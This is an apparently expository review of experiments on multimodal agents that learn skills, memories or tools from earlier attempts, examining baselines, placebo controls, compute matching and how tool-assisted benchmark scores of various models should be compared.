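During testing, the agent searches the store by the question, the picture, the tools it has used so far or a combination of these. It can search up to three times before each action and gets three pieces of advice per search. Unlike XSkill, MuSEAgent has no helper that rewrites the advice for the new picture, which makes it simpler in this respect, although the searches add computation.

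The tool-only baseline here is ReAct, a standard way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The scores are averages over V\*, HR-Bench 8K, MME-RealWorld-Lite and ZoomBench, another test of how well models see small details.

| Model | No tools | Tools only | Tools and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.74 | 55.75 | 65.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 39.13 | 50.17 | 57.23 |
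| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.62 | 64.67 | 69.76 |

For Qwen3-VL-32B, tools add 18.0 points and experience adds another 9.6. Two older methods that store one lesson per attempt, Reflexion and Expel, add only 1.6 and 1.2 points to the same tool-only score.

The average gives every benchmark equal weight, although their test halves range from 96 questions on V\* to 960 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Experience adds 14.6 points on V\*, 12.0 on HR-Bench and 10.0 on ZoomBench, but only 1.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. If every question counts equally, the overall gain is 5.0 points.

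Much of the benefit also depends on practising with questions from the same benchmark. When Wang, Jin and colleagues filled the store for each benchmark with advice from the other three, Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 59.64%, retaining 3.9 points of the 9.6-point gain. Across all 1,467 questions, the agent answered only 17 more correctly than the tool-only agent, and it did slightly worse on MME-RealWorld-Lite. V\* has only two kinds of question, so advice gathered on one half of the benchmark may serve almost as step-by-step instructions for the other half.

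Part of the gain may come from GPT-4o. The researchers tried four models as the reviewer, while Qwen3-VL-32B continued to answer the questions.

| Model that wrote the advice | V\* | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (tools only) | 70.83 | 66.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.12 | 75.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.08 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.33 | 73.00 |
| GPT-4o | 85.42 | 78.00 |

The agent answered 26 more questions correctly across the two benchmarks with GPT-4o's advice than with tools alone, and 16 more with its own advice. So Qwen3-VL-32B can apparently learn something useful from its own attempts if it knows which ones succeeded. GPT-4o's lead over the other reviewers is only seven to ten questions out of 196, which could be partly chance.

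The main results use GPT-4o and the best-scoring value of every other setting the researchers compared, such as the number of searches and the threshold for keeping advice. Those comparisons used the same test questions as the main results, so 65.30% is somewhat optimistic if the researchers chose the settings based on those scores.

### A no-tool score close to guessing

Qwen3-VL-32B's no-tool score in this study is surprisingly low. It answered 38 of the 96 V\* questions correctly (39.58%), barely above the roughly 36% expected from random guessing. Wang, Peng and colleagues, who ran the random-crop tests, measured 84.2% without tools for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on the full benchmark, and Ma and colleagues measured 82.7% for that model.

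The choice of questions can't explain the difference. Even if Qwen3-VL-32B had answered every question in the practice half correctly, its score on all of V\* would be only 69.6%. The same problem appears on the other two benchmarks that both studies used.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B, no tools (Wang, Peng and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-32B, no tools | Qwen3-VL-32B, tools only | Qwen3-VL-32B, tools and experience |
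|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 84.2 | 39.6 | 70.8 | 85.4 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 75.7 | 51.0 | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 54.7 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

The prompt is one possible cause. Wang, Jin and colleagues published only one evaluation prompt, in which they tell the model that it has tools and memory. If they also used it in the no-tool condition, the model may have tried to use tools it didn't have. Ma and colleagues found that describing a tool while forbidding its use sharply lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's V\* score, to 57.1%, but that is still well above 39.58%. Jiang and colleagues avoided this risk by writing a no-tool prompt that doesn't mention tools.

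The scoring method could also be responsible. Wang, Peng and colleagues extract the model's answer and, if it doesn't exactly match the correct one, have another model judge it. A stricter program might reject correct answers in an unexpected format. If the program couldn't parse half of the answers and counted them as wrong, a model that got 80% of the rest right would score 40%.

The third possibility is that the software reduced the image resolution too much, which would lower the no-tool score and make cropping the original file look very effective.

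The scores on the two types of V\* question are more consistent with lost visual detail than with unreadable answers. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 27.6% on questions about an object's attributes and 57.9% on questions about relative position. Guessing would score about 25% on the attribute questions, which have four options, and 50% on the position questions, which have two. The two larger models also scored 21 to 23 points higher on position questions than on attribute questions. Unreadable answers would probably have lowered both scores by a similar proportion.

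Qwen3-VL-32B must have received at least some images, because it scored 51% on HR-Bench, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. Images with too little resolution to show V\*'s small targets would fit both results, but a confusing prompt could also make a model guess. Wang, Jin and colleagues don't report the image resolution or how they extracted answers, so the cause is unknown.

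Whether tools appear to help on V\* depends on the no-tool baseline. With the published scores, the full agent gains 45.8 points over that baseline, and tools provide 31.2 of them, or 68%. If the no-tool score were 84.2%, the full agent would gain only 1.2 points, because tools would have lowered the score by 13.4 points before experience made up the loss. The 84.2% comes from a smaller model and the full set of questions, so it isn't an exact substitute, but a larger model from the same family should come close to it.

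The 14.6-point gain from experience on V\* doesn't depend on the no-tool score, because both agents in that comparison have tools. But whatever problem affected the no-tool score may also have affected the gain. If the original picture is too coarse to read, advice to locate the object and zoom in helps much more than it would with a clear picture.

The tool-only agent also looks weak. It scored 70.83% on V\* with 13 tools, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.1% with only a zoom tool in Wang, Peng and colleagues' tests. A better tool-only agent would leave less room for stored experience to raise the score.

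### Letting a model design the memory

XSkill and MuSEAgent follow developer-written rules about what to store and when to retrieve it. In *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience*, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write these rules instead. In their system, AutoMMemo, a memory is a Python program with two functions. One selects information from a finished attempt and stores it, and the other takes a new task and returns text and up to two pictures for the agent's prompt.

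To evaluate a program, the researchers let it build a memory from some of the training tasks and then had the agent attempt other training tasks with that memory. GPT-5 then used the score, the text the program had retrieved, and a few successes and failures to write a revised program. The search lasted 20 rounds, each of which either produced a new program or retested an old one. The final choice favoured programs that had scored well over several tests, to avoid picking one that had scored well once by chance.

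Sui and colleagues then froze the chosen memory and tested the agent on 170 AgentVista tasks and 252 MMSearch-Plus tasks. They also adapted XSkill to the same set-up. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | XSkill | AutoMMemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, AgentVista | 10.86 | 11.43 | 14.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMSearch-Plus | 5.77 | 8.40 | 11.46 |
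| GPT-5.4-nano, AgentVista | 8.37 | 5.92 | 10.95 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, MMSearch-Plus | 2.89 | 1.57 | 5.40 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, AgentVista | 17.87 | 21.75 | 28.81 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, MMSearch-Plus | 24.14 | 25.21 | 32.61 |

The agent without memory is the tool-only baseline. With Qwen3-VL-32B, it averaged 4.6 steps per AgentVista task, so it was presumably calling tools. The comparison can't show how much the tools contributed because it has no condition without them.

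AutoMMemo improved on the baseline in all six cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, so Sui and colleagues asked three people to check a sample without knowing which agent had produced each answer. For Qwen3-VL-32B on MMSearch-Plus, the human grades imply a gain of 5.5 points, close to the original 5.7.

As with XSkill, the improvement comes partly from marked training tasks and a strong outside model. It is less likely to come from a second look at the test picture, at least on AgentVista. AutoMMemo's programs can call vision models, but in the researchers' timing test, retrieval for an AgentVista task took 0.37 milliseconds, which is far too short for a model to examine a picture. XSkill's retrieval took 35 seconds.

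The gain doesn't seem to come from longer attempts either. With AutoMMemo, Qwen3-VL-32B took 3.3 steps per AgentVista task instead of 4.6 and used slightly fewer tokens. XSkill left the number of steps about the same but more than doubled token use, from 26,200 to 60,500.

XSkill improved scores less in Sui and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. Averaged over the two benchmarks, it changed the score by +1.6 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, −1.9 for GPT-5.4-nano and +2.5 for Qwen3.5-Plus. In Jiang and colleagues' main results, average gains on the same benchmarks were between 2.7 and 4.6 points. Sui and colleagues used different models and fewer training tasks (39 for AgentVista and 59 for MMSearch-Plus), so this isn't a strict replication. But GPT-5.4-nano's losses fit with the earlier sign that XSkill can hurt weaker models.

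Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-32B on MMSearch-Plus, and XSkill raised its score by similar amounts, 3.2 points for Jiang and colleagues and 2.6 for Sui and colleagues. The baselines differed more. Without stored knowledge, the agent scored 9.95% in the first study and 5.77% in the second, which used a different selection of tasks and allowed 15 steps instead of 20. As a result, Sui and colleagues' agent scored lower with XSkill, at 8.40%, than Jiang and colleagues' agent did without it. A researcher who compared these two scores could wrongly conclude that stored knowledge made the agent worse.

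## Tests of whether stored skills cause the improvement

XSkill, MuSEAgent and AutoMMemo mostly beat agents with the same tools and no memory, but what they learned from earlier tasks may not be the reason. A longer prompt, extra computation, a stronger model's advice or hints about the test could also raise the score. Each of the controls below rules out one alternative explanation.

| Control | Explanation it removes |
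|---|---|
| Irrelevant or shuffled entries of equal length | Any extra text of that length would have helped |
| A baseline with equal inference compute (the computation spent on answering) | More attempts or more reasoning would have helped as much |
| Self-written skills compared with human-written ones | The knowledge came from an expert, not from the agent |
| Counts of actual reuse | The gain came from another part of the system |
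| Unseen tasks | The memory contains answers to the test questions |

### Placebo memories

A placebo memory looks like the real one but contains nothing useful for the task. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses guidance about office supplies as the placebo, matched in length and format to model-written data-science skills. Agents passed 67.5% of tasks with the real skills, 66.9% with the office-supply text and 68.3% with neither. The real skills had no detectable benefit, and the extra text did no clear harm.

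In *VibeMemBench* (2026), real memories did help coding agents. The placebo, a short passage about a woman who cooks dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa, lowered the scores of three models by 0.7 to 3.4 points, but none of these drops was significant. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the gains from real memories, although the passage wasn't matched to them in length.

A placebo skill can easily have an effect of its own. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) compares a skill containing specific news-style rules with general news-writing advice of the same length without those rules. With the general advice, one model used a form that one of the rules requires in 15 of 43 news briefs, compared with one brief without the advice. The advice probably reminded the model of conventions it already knew. Comparing a skill with general advice on the same activity tests whether its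 specific rules add anything, but a placebo meant to have no effect must come from an unrelated activity.

Shuffled memories are a stricter control because they keep the style and subject of the real ones. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tests agents that save notes during long tasks and rely on them after their context is cleared. Erasing the notes lowered success by 14.1 points on average, and replacing them with notes of similar length from another task lowered it by 11.5, so most of the benefit depended on having the right notes. But these notes recorded progress on the current task, so their content was bound to matter more than that of general lessons from earlier tasks.

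*Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) reports similar experiments with images. It replaces the pictures in an agent's memory with photographs from other questions, or with scrambled versions that have similar overall visual statistics but no recognizable objects. With the same number of images in each condition, the agent scored 11.56 points higher with the real pictures than with the scrambled ones. This is good evidence that the model used what the pictures showed, but it tests recall of a particular picture, not whether the agent had learned a skill.

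*Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) is closer to a test of stored experience. It gives seven vision-language models worked examples before each question, chosen either for their similarity to the question or at random. The models did better with similar examples in 12 of 14 comparisons, with an average advantage of about 4 points on the visual task. The models see what an answer should look like in both conditions, so the advantage must come from the relevance of the examples. However, the examples weren't lessons from the models' own attempts.

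An equivalent test for XSkill or MuSEAgent would give the agent the same number of entries from the same memory, but retrieved for a different question. *MedEvoEval* (2026) uses this design with simulated doctors, comparing relevant memories with memories retrieved for a different patient. Mismatched advice could mislead the agent and so exaggerate the value of the real advice, as random crops did with zoom tools, so the experiment also needs a condition with no memory.

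Some gains are so large that extra text is unlikely to explain them. *MMSkills* (2026) tests skills containing both text and images on OSWorld, where agents operate a computer from screenshots. The skills raised Qwen3-VL-235B's success rate from 21.3% to 39.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 44.1% to 50.1%. They came from data outside the test. *MMSkills* also tests text-only skills and no skills, but neither comparison shows how much general advice about using a computer would have helped.

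### Skills written by people and by models

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared human-written and model-written skills on 87 tasks, such as finding flood risks in river data and building spreadsheets. The agents work in a computer terminal, so the benchmark does not test visual reasoning. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts per task. Human-written ("curated") skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

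They also tested self-generated skills with three of the agents. In one session, the model read the task and wrote skills for it without solving it. In a new session, the model attempted the task with those skills. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-generated | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
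| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

All three agents did worse with the self-generated skills than with no skills, so plausible-looking instructions alone are not enough to improve performance.

These agents wrote the skills before attempting the task, so their results don't show whether agents can learn from experience. XSkill and MuSEAgent, by contrast, learn from finished attempts.

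Something about the set-up other than the skills' content may be the main reason for the lower scores. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers audited, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills. If the researchers counted missing runs as failures, those runs could account for about three of Gemini's 11.5 lost points, but only about one of Codex's 11.3. The researchers chose the audited runs because the conditions gave very different results, so agents may have read the skills more often in other runs.

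The skills' content clearly mattered in some runs. One generated skill treated a 3D scan's units as millimetres and multiplied by the wrong factor, and the agent followed it without question. The researchers later changed the grading to accept that interpretation too. In the clearest success, the skill's author had worked inside the test environment and listed the exact faults to fix, so the skill was effectively an answer key. A test on unseen tasks would have revealed this, because the list would be useless for a different program.

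The evidence for curated skills is stronger. On the flood task, agents without a skill rarely passed because they invented their own statistical methods. With a skill that named the standard method and the functions that implement it, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Irrelevant text seems unlikely to produce that gain, but Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test irrelevant text of equal length.

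The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than a typical user would see. Reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions, and they took skills from the top quarter by quality. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reruns 84 of the tasks under more realistic conditions. Performance fell substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when other skills were mixed in with the useful ones.

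The size of the loss from self-generated skills is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier, 86-task version of SkillsBench. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions because the tasks, and sometimes the supplied skills, have changed.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out that runs in which the agent opened a skill differ in difficulty from runs in which it didn't, since an agent may look for help mainly when a task is hard. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't show whether the skill improved performance. Comparing all runs with skills available to all runs without them avoids this bias, but measures the effect of having the skills, not of using them. To find out which skills matter, *Not All Skills Help* (2026) includes or omits each one at random and compares the average results.

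### Libraries that agents hardly reused

Some agents store functions or proofs instead of advice, which makes reuse easier to count. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined two such systems in *Library Learning Doesn't*. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, which are small proved results that should help with later proofs, and TroVE stores Python functions. Both systems work on mathematics problems, not visual tasks, and both had been reported to be more accurate than simpler methods.

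LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. TroVE finished with 15 learned functions for 3,201 test questions. It reused two of these functions in correct solutions, one once and the other twice. Both were simple checks, one for whether a number is prime and one for whether it is a perfect square.

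A lemma can also help as an example without being copied, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues disabled reuse and ran both systems again. LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem when it couldn't share anything between problems, though this test had just 12. TroVE normally uses five of its 15 attempts per question to try to reuse stored functions. When the researchers had it write new code in those attempts instead, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, significantly in two. They suggested that the original gains came from correcting errors and from a majority vote over several answers.

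Two later studies looked at how much computation the systems used. One of them, *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), reran TroVE and its baseline, which writes code directly and stores nothing. TroVE's developers had reported 20% for TroVE and 12% for the baseline. When the baseline got 15 attempts per question, as TroVE did, it scored 24%. Fixing an error in how TroVE chose its final answer brought TroVE to 25%. Its lead shrank from 8 points to 1, and the remaining difference wasn't significant.

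In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) found a similar problem with LEGO-Prover. With GPT-4o, each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as one by a simpler prover without a library. With 50 attempts each on a fifth of the test problems, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler prover 23.1%. When they limited LEGO-Prover to nine attempts to equalize the cost, it solved 23.8%.

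The same study checked for looser kinds of reuse by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in later proofs. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover had retrieved were more likely than other lemmas to reappear in one proof, but no more likely to reappear in two. LEGO-Prover could therefore use a lemma, but its lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with more than one problem.

These results come from two systems running on older models. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the mathematics questions were too varied for reuse to help. Visual benchmarks may be more suitable, because many of their questions require the same measurement on different pictures. But the compute problem applies to them too. Since XSkill can greatly increase token use, a fair baseline would give the agent without memory the same number of tokens, which it could use for extra attempts and a majority vote.

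### When the learned knowledge is a tool

In *Transductive Visual Programming*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built TVP, an agent that turns its own solutions into new tools. TVP answers questions about 3D scenes, such as how many cabinets would equal the combined height of a sofa and a television. It starts with five basic tools, which locate objects, measure their boxes in the image, estimate depth, answer simple visual questions and check whether two boxes show the same object.

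For each question, GPT-4o writes four candidate programs and rates them without seeing the correct answer. TVP stores the best program as an example if its rating is high enough. When several stored programs follow the same pattern, a second model combines them into a general function, such as one that computes the ratio of two objects' real sizes. TVP adds the function to the tool library only if the old programs still work when rewritten to use it.

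A learned function like this is both stored knowledge and a tool the agent can call. A useful test for classifying the gain is whether the function gives the agent information it couldn't otherwise get. The size-ratio function only combines tools the agent already had, so its benefit should count as learned knowledge. A newly installed depth estimator would count as new tool access, even if the agent had chosen to install it.

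An experiment to test whether stored skills cause the improvement would give every version of the agent the same initial tools and number of attempts, and change only the library. Wu and colleagues came close to this by running TVP with stored examples and the five basic tools, but no learned tools. They made three passes through the 501 questions of Omni3D-Bench, with these overall scores in percent.

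| Version | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and learned tools | 31.3 | 31.9 | 33.3 |
| Examples only | 31.7 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

The learned tools added 1.8 points by the third pass, or about nine of the 501 questions. With one run of each version, this difference could easily be chance. On the hardest questions, the learned tools lowered the score by 4.5 points in the first pass and raised it by 6.7 in the third. This fits the idea that the library improves with experience, but these results come from even fewer questions.

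The stored examples may not have helped much either. The version with only examples scored 31.7% in the first pass, which began with an empty library, and did no better once the library had filled. It beat an earlier system, VADAR (29.9%), but that lead may therefore come from writing four programs and picking the best. A version with the basic tools, four candidate programs and no stored examples would test this.

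TVP reused its tools, unlike LEGO-Prover and TroVE. It created 61 tools and kept 11 after merging similar ones, and 36.3% of its programs used only learned tools. But frequent reuse doesn't prove that the tools improved accuracy. In the third pass, programs that used learned tools scored 31.0%, below the overall 33.3%. Those programs may have handled harder questions, so the lower score doesn't show that the tools reduced accuracy.

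TVP also built its library from the questions on which Wu and colleagues tested it. It never saw the correct answers, but by the second pass it had stored solutions to many of the questions. The researchers therefore froze the library and tested TVP on 256 questions from three other benchmarks. TVP scored 52.3%, compared with 42.6% for GPT-4o without tools and 32.8% for VADAR. This makes it unlikely that TVP had only memorized solutions to Omni3D-Bench. But the comparison with GPT-4o combines the benefits of the basic tools, the examples and the learned tools, and VADAR is a different system. Isolating the library's effect would require running TVP on these questions with the basic tools alone.

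Learned functions may matter less to an agent that writes good code. *SpatialClaw* (2026) removed its spatial agent's ready-made geometry functions but kept the perception models and general Python libraries. The agent performed about as well as before, apparently because it could write the missing calculations itself.

*EvoSpatial* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that TVP lacks. Its agent learns written skills and new functions from its attempts, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers let it learn from about 20% of the questions in each of ten benchmarks, then froze the library and tested the agent on the rest. They kept questions about the same picture together so that no test picture appeared during learning. All four versions had the same initial tools and execution budget, and none could add functions to the library during the test. The scores are percentages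 averaged over three runs.

| | Initial functions | Learned functions added |
|---|---|---|
| Initial skills | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Learned skills added | 63.8 | 65.4 |

Learned functions alone add 2.0 points, and learned skills alone add 1.8. Together they add 3.4, which is 0.4 less than the sum of their separate gains. Yu and colleagues call the two complementary, which is fair if it means that using both helps more than using either alone, but there is no sign that either makes the other more effective.

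The initial tools seem to have contributed more than the learning. The same base model averages 56.0% on these ten benchmarks without tools, so the initial tools add about 6 points and the learned library another 3.4. The split is approximate because the no-tool scores come from SpatialClaw's developers and cover all the questions, not just the 80% used in this test.

Some of the 3.4 points also depend on extra work at test time. A model selects skills and writes guidance on how to apply each one to the current question. Without this guidance, the score fell from 65.4% to 64.1%, although the library was unchanged. Giving the agent the same guidance step with an irrelevant library would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra work.

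A library learned only from ERQA raised the average on 18 other benchmarks by 1.73 points, and one learned only from MindCube raised it by 1.76. These gains are about half as large as when the library was learned and tested on the same benchmarks, though the two tests cover different questions. This suggests that some of what the agent learned is general and some is specific to the kind of question it practised on.

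Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a less strict test in *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning*. Their agent answers each question before seeing the correct answer, then uses that answer to improve its library for later questions. The final score therefore includes the benefit of seeing correct answers to earlier questions from the same benchmark. EvoSpatial's test with a frozen library is better evidence of what an agent can carry over to new questions when it isn't given correct answers.

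## Frontier models' scores with tools and what they show about capability

Many of the agents in the earlier experiments are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some of them score almost the same when they can't use their tools. Larger commercial models can write code and search the web over many turns, so tools may help them more. Su and colleagues tested this for two such models on AgentVista by giving them only some of the tools at a time.

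### Which tools help on AgentVista

In one condition, the agent could process images with code but couldn't search. In another, it could search for text and pictures and read web pages but couldn't crop anything or run code. The remaining two conditions allowed all the tools or none. Su and colleagues adjusted the prompt so that it described only the available tools. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the number of tasks solved out of 209 in brackets.

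| Tools available | Gemini-3-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18 (38) | 13.40 (28) |
| Image tools | 20.10 (42) | 17.22 (36) |
| Search | 26.32 (55) | 13.40 (28) |
| All | 27.27 (57) | 17.70 (37) |

Search let Gemini-3-Pro solve 17 more tasks, while image tools added only four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained eight tasks from image tools and none from search.

Search raised Gemini's score by supplying facts that the photographs lacked, so the gain doesn't show that its visual perception improved. In the search condition it had only the original photographs, so it must already have extracted enough information from them to determine what to look up. Image search is a partial exception, because a clear picture of a product can help a model recognize the same product in a blurry photograph, but all the models used image search less than the other tools.

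Su and colleagues suggest that Gemini gains more from search because it extracts more reliable clues from the image. This fits their error analysis, in which misidentifying part of the image was the most common failure for all four models they examined. An agent that mistakes one product for another will find accurate facts about the wrong product. However, Gemini might just write better queries. Telling Sonnet what the image shows and then letting it search would distinguish the two explanations.

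How often a model uses a tool is a poor indicator of how much the tool helps. The Claude models called web search more than any other tool, yet Sonnet solved no more tasks with search than without it.

The two models' gains from search differ by 17 tasks. If each model's results with and without search have a correlation of 0.5, that difference has a standard error of about eight tasks, so it is probably real. Their gains from image tools differ by only four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

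The scores give little support to another of Su and colleagues' conclusions, that combining image tools with search is important. Gemini solved two more tasks with both kinds of tool than with search alone, and Sonnet solved one more with both than with image tools alone. The interaction between the two kinds of tool is −2 tasks for Gemini and +1 for Sonnet, so neither model shows any real sign that the tools work better together.

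While building AgentVista, Su and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Flash on the candidate tasks and kept only those they judged to require at least two categories of tool. Surprisingly, Gemini-3-Pro still solved 55 tasks with search alone and 38 with no tools. The answers are mostly short phrases or numbers, so lucky guesses can't explain many of these successes. A better model may be able to solve a task without the tools that a weaker one needs.

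### Scores with and without tools for newer models

Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the company's newest models, lists vision among the improvements. Measuring what tools contribute, though, requires scores for the same model with and without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, gives both scores on three visual benchmarks. It also gives them for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and for Opus 5, from another line of Claude models.

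| Benchmark and condition | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, no tools | 36.6 | 29.6 | 42.6 |
| Chartography, tools | 84.2 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| BenchCAD, no tools | 37.6 | 36.6 | 43.7 |
| BenchCAD, tools | 67.5 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| GDP.pdf, no tools | 82.7 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| GDP.pdf, tools | 87.1 | 85.5 | 85.1 |

Each score is on a scale from 0 to 100 and is the average of five runs at the highest effort setting. The effort setting controls how much computation a model uses for an answer. The tools were a cropping tool and a container, which is an isolated computing environment. The container held the image or document and standard software libraries.

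Chartography has 100 tasks on specialized charts, such as the Kaplan–Meier curves that show how many patients in a trial survive over time. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer. Tools more than double Fable 5.1's score, a far larger gain than any of the open zooming agents showed. With code, a model can find the pixels where a curve crosses a given date and convert their height into a value on the axis. It can also zoom in to read the chart. The model had both tools at once, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

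Extra computation is unlikely to be the main reason scores rise with tools. Anthropic tested the models at several effort levels and found that cropping and analysing the image with code could be much more cost-effective than additional thinking alone.

In BenchCAD, the model sees a machine part from several angles and writes a program that reconstructs it in 3D. The score is the volume shared by the part and the reconstruction, divided by the total volume they cover together. If each fills 100 small cubes and they share 80, they cover 120 cubes together, so the score is 80/120, or 0.67 (shown as 67 in the table).

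On BenchCAD, a model with tools can run its program, compare the resulting shape with the pictures and correct the code before submitting it, whereas a model without tools has to submit the program without running it. Anthropic credits this visual checking for much of the benefit of extra computation on the benchmark. A closer look at the original pictures would not let the model test a draft in this way.

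GDP.pdf asks 100 questions about long professional documents and scores each answer against a list of conditions. Tools changed the three models' scores by only −0.3 to +4.4 points, even though the no-tool runs had a slight handicap because Anthropic cut off documents that were too large to send. These models could apparently read most of what they needed directly from the pages.

A single figure for the benefit of tools would mean little, as the contrast with Chartography shows. With the same kinds of tool, Fable 5.1 gains 43.6 points on one benchmark and loses 0.3 on another.

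### Changes between model generations

Ma and colleagues split the change in score with tools into the change in score without tools plus the change in the gap between the two scores. This identity also works for two successive models, and the table applies it to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Benchmark | Change with tools | Change without tools | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | +2.0 | +6.0 | −4.0 |
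| BenchCAD | +16.8 | +6.1 | +10.7 |
| GDP.pdf | −2.0 | +2.7 | −4.7 |

The model improved without tools on all three benchmarks, but the gap grew on one and shrank on two. Chartography and GDP.pdf have only 100 tasks each, so the changes on them may be partly noise.

On Chartography, tools cut the failure rate by 75% for Fable 5 and by 76% for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Without tools, Fable 5 failed 63.4% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 failed 57.4%. The gap between scores with and without tools was smaller for Fable 5.1 because it had fewer failures left to fix, not because it used its tools less well. Opus 5 had the lowest score without tools and the largest gap.

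The wiki jc-aiwiki lists a similar narrowing on CharXiv, an older test of reading scientific charts. Tools raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.5% to 89.9% and Fable 5 from 88.9% to 93.5%, so the gain from tools fell from 9.4 points to 4.6. The figures are second-hand, but they show that tools add less as a benchmark becomes easy, as had already happened with V\* in 2025.

BenchCAD shows that the ability to use tools can improve separately from unaided performance. Fable 5 scored one point higher than Opus 5 without tools but 14.6 points lower with them. No one could have predicted the gap with tools from the unaided scores, which were nearly equal.

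### Why scores from different tests are hard to compare

Comparisons between companies' models usually involve several differences at once. In Anthropic's Chartography comparison, the scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash come from Surge AI, the benchmark's developer, which tested them without tools. These scores are comparable only with Claude's no-tool scores, and even that comparison is uneven because Gemini ran at medium effort and Claude at maximum.

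Effort settings also differ in comparisons of the newest models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a coding test on which Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium. More effort doesn't always help. Fable scored lower at its highest setting, which cost $44.70 per task, than at its second-highest.

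The form of the input can affect a score more than the choice of model. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about old US Treasury documents. Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the documents as extracted text. Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks, which created the benchmark, gave it the documents as images. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so most of the 9.2-point difference probably comes from the test set-up. Fable 5.1 beat Mythos 5 by only 1.9 points when both received extracted text.

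Sometimes a second model supplies some of the answers in a test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's safety filters complicated independent tests of Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead of Fable. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would miss it. The API returned a refusal for the same prompts, and the tester had to either count a failure or send the prompt to Opus.

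Both choices are defensible. Counting a refusal as a failure measures how useful Fable is on its own with its filters on, while letting Opus answer measures the product a customer would use. Neither shows what Fable could have done with the flagged prompt.

The backup model often completes only a small share of the turns. On one programming benchmark, Anthropic reports that it completed at least one turn in 72% of Fable 5.1's runs but under 1% of all turns. On OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, Fable 5.1 instead scored zero on every task where the filters intervened, which Anthropic says probably lowered its overall score.

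### Three claims about a higher score

People often use a higher score to support one of three claims, each of which needs a different comparison.

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| This system scores higher | Two complete systems on the same questions, with the same grading |
| This model is more capable | Two models with the same tools, prompt, input and effort |
| This agent has learned | One model with the same tools, before and after its experience, on new tasks |

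A higher score supports the first claim even if the cause of the gain is unknown. If Fable 5.1 reads charts correctly twice as often with a container as without one, a hospital that wants survival curves read accurately should use the version with the container. The comparison should still include what each system costs to run, since one may have made many more attempts than the other.

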